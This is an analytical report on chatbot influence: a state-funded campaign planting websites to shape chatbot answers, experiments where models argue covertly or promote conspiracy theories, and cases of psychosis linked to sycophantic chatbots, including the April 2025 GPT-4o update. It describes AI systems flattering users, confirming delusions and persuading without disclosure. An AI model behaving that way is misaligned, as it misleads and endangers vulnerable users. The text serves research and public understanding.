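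In September 2025 Israel hired Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's campaign manager in 2020. The first contract with his firm, Clock Tower X, was worth $6 million and mostly covered content for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, according to Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms*. In the agreement, quoted in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), the firm also promised websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots and noted that his public filings had disclosed the work.

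The contractors built nine websites, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did the technical work, told Axios that nobody can directly persuade an AI system and that the aim was to make such systems more likely to retrieve the information. He was describing something closer to search engine optimization, the practice of getting a site to appear higher in search results, though the press often calls such work "LLM poisoning".

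The Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, puts the total value of Parscale's contract at $46.5 million. A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, $31.5 million in all, and labels each "Digital Advertising". The filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention chatbots, so the contract's total value shouldn't be taken as the price of influencing them.

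A second project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, appeared in August 2026. It looked like an American think tank, but according to a notice at the foot of its website, an advertising firm called Piro had created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, counted its output on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism. Many of the reports had titles phrased as questions that someone might type into a chatbot, and none named an author. 404 Media, in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, ran three of them through AI-detection software, which classified all three as machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but 124 reports in nine days would be unusually fast for human researchers.

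Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which it promises will shape how chatbots describe a brand. But Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* notes that the firm's agreement with Israel doesn't list influencing AI as a purpose. The $900,000 work order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) covers a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and its largest item is $400,000 for video production. Daniel Rosenberg, one of Piro's founders, said the firm was putting accurate facts on the public record and countering misinformation. The case that the Hanover Institute was writing for chatbots is strong, but it rests on the form of the reports and on Piro's advertising. The filings don't show what the Hanover project cost.

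The reports also differ from disinformation. Responsible Statecraft found that they sometimes contradicted the Israeli government, for example by calling one of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's explanations for antisemitism on campuses weak. A chatbot that cited them might give a slanted account without stating anything false, which an audit that checks only for false claims would miss.

Accounts of the results conflict. Parscale's team told Axios that popular chatbots were using information from its sites but gave no data, and when Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in words taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. But according to Responsible Statecraft, which the Quincy Institute publishes, the news outlet Drop Site found that several chatbots often cited the sites and that others, especially Copilot and Gemini, had been trained on them. Citations are good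 evidence that a chatbot retrieved a page. Training is harder to establish because developers rarely let outsiders see what a commercial model learned from, and finding a page in the training data wouldn't show that it changed any answers.

In a Hebrew article published the same day as his English one, Wullman reported that Israeli official sources admitted spending millions with disappointing results so far. In a Pew survey that Axios cites, 60 percent of Americans had an unfavorable view of Israel, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The war and much else affected that figure, which might have been higher without the campaign. According to the Washington Examiner, the contract calls for judging Clock Tower X partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, but no one can tell from a chatbot's citations whether its users changed their minds.

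## How far a conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs

A false answer matters only if it changes what the user thinks or does. Researchers usually test this by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. In most of these experiments the chatbot argues openly for one side, which a poisoned assistant probably wouldn't do. A few more closely resemble a poisoning attack, and one followed people through two months of ordinary use.

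### Nine minutes of political argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers calculated the effect as

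effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement in the control group

The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. That advantage isn't settled, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

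Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9. Someone who only plants text on the web can't write a chatbot's instructions or choose its later training, so these methods are more useful to the company that runs the chatbot than to an outsider.

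The persuasive models were also less accurate. When GPT-4o's instructions called for facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, which depended on how many claims a model made. Another model became no more persuasive when the team told it to make up information.

People are bad at noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether participants thought their partner had made things up. In the same experiments, chatbots changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared against debaters who had received extra coaching, but only when the researchers made the chatbot write as slowly and briefly as a person.

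### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a candidate in a heated election should be harder to change than opinions about an obscure policy. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested this for a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

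Czarnek told Polskie Radio that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump on a 100-point scale, and that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. These shifts are small, but about four times as large as those from video advertisements in earlier American elections.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of roughly 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate they liked less. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that about one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 Americans. Most Americans probably already had firm views of Trump and Harris, which would explain much of the difference. Someone who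 poisoned a chatbot's training would face the same resistance on any subject that people already argue about.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and found that belief was still lower two months later. A chatbot that can do this might also be able to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

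Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed belief by about as much as the version without safeguards, in both directions.

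The effect varied much more among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief when it promoted conspiracy theories to 4.6 points and left its debunking about as effective as before. That safeguard depends on the model distinguishing true claims from false ones, so it might not help if poisoning had trained the model to treat a falsehood as true. In some misleading conversations, the chatbot made mostly accurate claims, selected to suggest a false conclusion.

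The new beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The researchers corrected everyone immediately, which was right, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The victims of a real operation wouldn't all get a correction, let alone within minutes.

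Participants were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. When Costello and colleagues asked them to draft a social media post about the theory, chatbots that had promoted it had little effect on the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it. Debunking reduced that proportion by 24 percentage points. This is one of the more reassuring results, because panic and rumor depend on people passing things on, but participants didn't actually post anything.

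### Assistants with an undisclosed slant

A poisoned assistant would look like an ordinary one, and its users would ask their own questions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a similar situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine.

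In several of the comparisons, supporters of both parties moved toward the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own politics. In the other task, participants divided a city's budget and then discussed their choices with the model. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

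About 54 percent of participants who used a biased model noticed the bias, and they seemed to change their answers as much as those who didn't notice. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing gave some protection. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. They also wrote the bias into the model's instructions, which made it far more consistent than the faint preferences that usually remain after poisoning and post-training.

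An assistant may affect opinions on a subject without answering questions about it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one answer, and their opinions in a later survey shifted toward it. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people with strong views were more likely to resist a chatbot's framing, and that some moved the opposite way.

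### How long the effects last

Most of these effects fade, though the rate varies.

| Experiment | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues: US presidential candidates | About 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: British political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

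In the longest follow-up, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If effects kept fading at the first month's rate of about 60 percent, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The two British experiments used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part may last.

A chatbot's effect on feelings about other people may fade faster than its effect on opinions about policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer toward them, but most of that effect disappeared within a week. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people whom a chatbot had persuaded to judge behavior more leniently were just as lenient two weeks later. That experiment had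 only a few dozen participants, so it's weak evidence against the larger studies.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test outside a survey. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation.

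The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). At the end of the study, other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their opinions shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, one open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by 1 point, which could be chance.

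This was partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. Overall, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations.

The arguments also had little effect when they did appear. Velez and colleagues estimate that they moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The arguments typically took up 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received its arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded, and the effect showed no clear sign of growing over time.

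Users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to change users' beliefs would risk losing customers, but an outsider who poisoned the chatbot's training wouldn't care about that.

The altered chatbot in this experiment had to steer conversations toward its subject, whereas a poisoned assistant would mostly affect people who had asked about the subject themselves. A smaller test in the same study is more relevant to those people. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favorable account and others a balanced one. The favorable account shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

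Some features of the main experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But they deliberately kept the arguments mild, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A chatbot trained to persuade, or one that drew on biased web pages, might have been more persuasive.

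### From one conversation to a whole population

Several conditions that make a chatbot persuasive in a survey experiment are missing in ordinary use. Researchers pay participants to talk about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would choose to have such long, demanding conversations. Everything the experimental chatbot writes also serves one assigned goal, whereas a poisoned assistant might repeat a falsehood in one sentence of an otherwise accurate answer. Nobody argues the other side during the experiment, but a real user may hear it from a spouse, a newspaper or another chatbot the same day.

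Beliefs about plain facts could be an exception. Most of these experiments measured opinions on topics where people already had views. Someone who asks whether a local bridge is closed has no opinion to defend and may just believe the answer.

A rough calculation shows how a measured effect shrinks across a population. The average shift among all users after a month is

average shift = r × a × m × d

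where r is the share of users who raise the subject, a is the share of those who get the altered answer, m is the immediate shift, and d is the part that remains after a month. Two of the values come from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments: m is 9.4 points and d is about 0.4. The other two are assumptions. Suppose that r is 1 percent and that a is 100 percent, which is very generous to the attacker. Then

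0.01 × 1 × 9.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04 points

on a 100-point scale. With an assumed billion users, 10 million people would end up about 4 points closer to the planted view, and the rest would not have moved.

The result depends heavily on r. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The share of users who ever raise the subject must be higher. If each user had 40 conversations a month and the subject came up at random (both assumptions), the share would be

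r = 1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

and the average shift would be about 0.7 points. That is probably too high, because people interested in elections are likely to ask about them repeatedly. If the altered answers had only a fifth of the effect of an open argument, as in the eight-week study, the figure would fall to about 0.14. Shifts of this size could decide a very close election, but they are much too small to destabilize a society.

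### Getting people to act

A mass disturbance also requires people to act, and how much a chatbot changes opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

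The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but the additional petition signatures came mainly from people who did. Straus similarly thinks Rwandan radio emboldened people who were already hard-liners. An attacker might therefore find it easier to stir up an existing movement than to create one. But signing a petition is quick and free, and none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could get people to empty their bank accounts or desert from an army.

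## Whether chatbots can cause psychological breakdown, and in how many people

The persuasion experiments measured how much paid volunteers changed their opinions. No ethics board would approve a similar experiment that tried to make people psychotic, so the evidence on breakdown comes from patients, chat logs and the companies' own statistics.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its best-known symptoms are hallucinations and delusions (beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them). AI-associated psychosis is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that some people therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

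### A patient who had never been psychotic

Pierre and colleagues published the case of a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. During another sleepless night, she asked it to help her find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier.

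ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she left after seven days.

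Three months later she became ill again. She had stopped taking the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and then she lost sleep while traveling. By then GPT-4o had been replaced by GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that lack of sleep, stimulants or an underlying illness might have been enough to cause them.

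The chat logs from before her first hospital stay, however, suggest that ChatGPT contributed to her delusion. People with psychosis sometimes believe that a television presenter is speaking to them, but ChatGPT actually answered this patient's questions and supplied material for her delusion. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it played a part in forming the delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it.

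A case report cannot test whether a chatbot caused a breakdown because it has nobody to compare the patient with. Heavy chatbot use before a breakdown may also be an effect of the illness, since a person on the verge of mania often sleeps little and has racing thoughts, and may spend the night talking to a chatbot as a result. Press reports are even harder to interpret. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) quotes a warning that they may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that people in these cases are often staying up all night and avoiding company. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the published cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

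Another explanation is that chatbots may supply the subject of a delusion without causing it. People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Someone who now believes that a chatbot is watching him might once have believed the same of a satellite.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest collection of personal accounts, 185 reports sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102. Nearly half of those 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and grandiose beliefs were more common than beliefs about persecution. More than half of all 185 reports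 described social isolation, about a sixth described job loss, and four described a death by suicide.

Among users who wrote about themselves, 55 percent reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, although only 8 percent reported an earlier psychotic disorder. Across all reports, the share mentioning a diagnosis was 32 percent, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses, so the lower figure isn't evidence that chatbots mostly harm people who were well before. Everyone in the collection had chosen to report harm, and nobody checked the accounts against medical records. The reports are good evidence of what such episodes look like, but not of how common they are.

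### How agreement could feed a delusion

The leading explanation is a loop between the chatbot and the user. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as plausible, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot develops further. A friend might eventually object or change the subject. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) adds the user's own vulnerabilities and habits to this explanation, which it describes as provisional.

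A simple calculation shows why agreement can be so misleading. For someone who treats a chatbot's agreement as evidence,

new odds = old odds × p(agrees | belief is true) / p(agrees | belief is false)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his neighbors are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 99. He assumes the chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. After it agrees five times, his odds are 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91 percent. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its answers were not evidence, and he should still be at 1 percent. He was also wrong to count five answers from one source as though five people had investigated separately.

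*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a fuller mathematical model, in which sycophancy can make even a user who reasons perfectly from the available evidence very confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true statements to offer. The model shows that the loop doesn't require mental illness or poor reasoning, but it can't show how often the loop occurs in real people.

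*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had been harmed. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Several people had developed rituals or felt they had supernatural powers. The sample is too small to compare models reliably, but GPT-5 still showed some sycophancy.

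Anthropic's researchers looked for similar behavior in ordinary use by having language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). In conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, sycophantic agreement was the most common cause, ahead of unjustified precision and well ahead of invented facts. In one group of conversations, Claude called everyday coincidences proof that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting the user. The users usually asked for confirmation and built on each answer.

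These users mostly brought their false beliefs with them, whereas most data poisoning experiments tried to make a model state a particular falsehood. To make such conversations more common, an attacker would have to make the assistant more agreeable on every subject, which a planted claim about a vaccine or a war would not do.

The loop may not explain every case. Morrin and colleagues found that only 50 of the 102 reports with clear delusions described the chatbot validating the user's beliefs. Some accounts were short, and relatives may never have seen the conversations, so the true share could be higher. But some users may have become delusional without much encouragement, as Pierre and colleagues' patient apparently did the second time.

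### Counting signs, conversations and patients

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate, that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people.

The figure of 560,000 counts people who showed possible signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whatever caused the illness. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 1 person in 300, or about 2.7 million people in a random group of that size. ChatGPT's users are not a random group, and many people with schizophrenia would show no signs of it in a given week's messages. Still, the figure would not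 be surprising even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as any test for a rare condition does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.02 percent of users really show such signs. If the system catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users, the share it flags is

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.05% ≈ 0.07%

Almost three-quarters of those users would be false alarms. The estimate could also miss people who hide their symptoms or don't discuss them with a chatbot. A weekly figure doesn't show how many different people are affected over a year. At the same rate, today's 1 billion weekly users would include about 700,000 with possible signs, but OpenAI has changed its models since it made the estimate.

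An update to GPT-5 seems to have improved its answers in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65 percent. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These tests measured only what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show whether fewer users became ill.

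Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The closeness to OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which can happen to a healthy user. One person could also account for many conversations.

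The researchers found evidence in 0.048 percent of conversations with Claude that the user had actually come to hold a distorted belief, for example because the user had acted on it. They think the true rate is higher, since most people don't come back to tell a chatbot what happened next. The rate would probably also be higher for a chatbot used mainly for personal matters. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, where the risk of any of the distortions they studied was below 1 percent, compared with about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle. The study covered only Claude and mostly measured the potential for harm, as Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* points out.

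Medical records are a closer measure of illness. The newest study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Zachary Bergson and colleagues examined the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

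*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes how researchers searched about 578,000 clinical records for words related to AI, kept the patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read those records themselves. Of the 73 people who remained, 28 had psychosis linked to chatbots, another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it, and 17 used chatbots in ordinary ways. The second group supports the view that psychosis often incorporates whatever technology is around. If their doctors had assumed that any delusion about AI came from a chatbot, the count of cases linked to chatbots would have doubled.

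The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 chatbot cases and was mainly the subject of the delusion in six. Only three patients appeared to have developed new symptoms because of it. Even so, 17 of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis, a much larger share than among the patients with AI delusions but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that always offers an answer.

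The true number of cases at Vanderbilt was probably higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or a patient mentions it. The study also missed people who never sought treatment there. But it used a rating scale that nobody has clinically validated, and some of the 28 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The percentage is a share of all mental health patients, most of whom came for conditions other than psychosis, so it doesn't apply to the general population.

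| Source | Group counted | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with Claude | Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with Claude | Evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
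| Psychiatric News | Mental health patients at one center over about three years | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% |

None of these rates measures how many people become psychotic because of a chatbot, since none comes with a rate for similar people who don't use chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally carried out something close to the attack this kind of harm would require. An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and agree with them far too much. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and withdrew the update within days. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check.

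OpenAI's update changed the assistant's manner with every user, on every subject, without a trigger. OpenAI could do this because it controls post-training, and even with that control it did not foresee the result. No one has shown that an outsider can achieve anything similar by publishing text on the web.

Little is known about how the update affected users' mental health. Morrin and colleagues had onset dates for 86 reports, most of them between April and September 2025. But OpenAI had withdrawn the update by early May, so it can't directly explain episodes that began in the summer. In April, ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember earlier conversations, which could strengthen a loop by carrying a delusion from one chat to the next, and the number of users was growing. The Human Line Project started collecting the reports in August 2025, when people were more likely to report recent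 episodes.

A similar rise among users of Claude, a competitor's chatbot, is another reason for caution, because OpenAI's update can't have directly caused it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in feedback from Claude users during 2025, particularly after May. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the researchers could not say whether the models, the mix of users or something else was responsible.

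The Vanderbilt researchers noted that 24 of their 28 patients came for treatment after the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and they linked this to the model's known sycophancy. But the period after the release made up 23 of the roughly 40 months they studied, so about 16 patients would have come during it if cases had been spread evenly. Growth in chatbot use could account for much of the difference.

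No published study appears to have compared psychiatric emergencies during the few days of the update with those in the weeks before and after. Such a comparison might find no increase even if sycophancy is dangerous, because a few days may be too short for most loops to develop. The median length of chatbot use in Morrin and colleagues' reports was 12 months, although Pierre and colleagues' patient became ill much faster. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a training change can make an assistant more sycophantic for everyone at once, but almost no evidence of how many people such a change would make ill.

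The problem could also return without an attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. Training a model to earn such ratings may therefore reward answers that strengthen delusions. In a separate test, an automatic rating system trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more harmful response higher.

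### RAND's assessment of the security threat

In a December 2025 RAND report, Treyger and colleagues asked whether an adversary could cause such episodes deliberately. They describe the available cases as sparse and uneven. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* says they found 49 cases, about half in people with earlier mental health conditions. RAND's summary says most of the people affected had earlier conditions or delusions, and a minority might have had neither. Both could be true if some people had undiagnosed delusions.

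Treyger and colleagues say that the thin evidence limits how confidently anyone can estimate the number of cases, and that estimates depend largely on how one defines the condition. Counting only new delusions in healthy people would give a much lower number than also counting patients whose existing delusions got worse.

Any estimate of this kind has to multiply several uncertain quantities. In general form,

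cases = users × share susceptible × share of those who use chatbots intensively × share of those who become psychotic

If the highest plausible value for each of the three shares is five times the lowest, the highest estimate would be 125 times the lowest (5³). For example, if the lowest estimate were 40 cases a year, the highest would be 5,000. Better data on one share would narrow this range, but nobody has measured any of them well.

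The report considers three kinds of scenario. In "epistemic drift", chatbots reinforce delusions without anyone intending it. In weaponization, an adversary tries to cause this. In the third, a future artificial general intelligence (an AI at least as capable as people across most tasks) pursues harmful goals of its own. Real cases exist only for drift, and Treyger and colleagues expect its most plausible forms to be limited in scale and unlikely to be concentrated among people who matter to national security.

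They found several kinds of constraints that apply across the scenarios: technological and practical, biopsychological, market-based and strategic. As examples, Kiplinger says that the leading AI companies would probably spot a campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and a delusion doesn't easily turn into action. People with AI-related delusions have sometimes become violent, but more often they stop taking medication or withdraw from other people.

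According to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an article in the homeland security magazine HSToday, RAND's most extreme example of mass harm is a repeat of the Rwandan genocide. The article calls this unlikely and says that a rise in killings, suicides and other violence is more plausible. A small rise could do serious harm over many years in a country as large as the United States. It would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the rate of violence, and harder still to attribute to a chatbot.

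Treyger and colleagues conclude that the greater concern is an attack on particular individuals or defined groups whose impaired judgment could affect national security. The logic is sound, because one person with access to weapons or secrets could do more damage than thousands of people without such access. But these scenarios are hypothetical. The attacker would need someone who was both important and susceptible, and a person who became psychotic might be of no use to the attacker.

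This conclusion also makes data poisoning look less suitable for the purpose. Someone who publishes text on the open web may reach millions of people through a model, but can't choose which of them it affects. The Stasi, by contrast, studied each target before trying to undermine that person's confidence. HSToday reports RAND's view that controlling 0.1 percent of the training data could make a model produce false information or gibberish. The experiments described earlier support that for small models, but neither behavior is the patient, personal encouragement that appears in the chat logs.

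Most of RAND's recommendations would help whether or not anyone attacks. It wants doctors to ask patients about heavy chatbot use, developers to report how often their models reinforce delusions, and researchers to follow users over time. These measures would also provide the figures needed for a confident estimate.

### Wide use and the number of susceptible people

One reasonable reading of these numbers is that almost any rate becomes serious when a billion people use a product. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. If a medicine taken by a billion people made one in 100,000 of them psychotic, it would injure 10,000 people, and regulators would not dismiss the problem just because the rate was low.

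The other reading is that biology and earlier vulnerability limit the total. Most people can talk to a flattering chatbot for months without becoming psychotic, and some of those who do become psychotic would have done so anyway. What matters is the number of additional cases:

additional cases = N × v × (r₁ − r₀)

where N is the number of users, v is the share who are both susceptible and heavy users, r₁ is their risk of psychosis with the chatbot, and r₀ is their risk without it. Suppose that N is a billion, that v is one in 1,000, and that a more sycophantic assistant raises the yearly risk in this group from 10 to 15 percent. All but the first of these values are invented. The result is 50,000 additional cases a year worldwide. However sycophantic the assistant became, the total could not exceed the million people in the group.

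That limit is less firm than it looks in the formula, because people move in and out of the vulnerable group. Grief, a new medication or a few nights without sleep can put someone at risk who was well a month earlier, and a chatbot that keeps people up at night or away from their friends may itself enlarge the group. Earlier illness also isn't always visible, and the three Vanderbilt patients whose symptoms seemed to start with a chatbot may have been ill already. Still, no clinical evidence suggests that v could approach the share of a population that would have to break down before a society stopped functioning.

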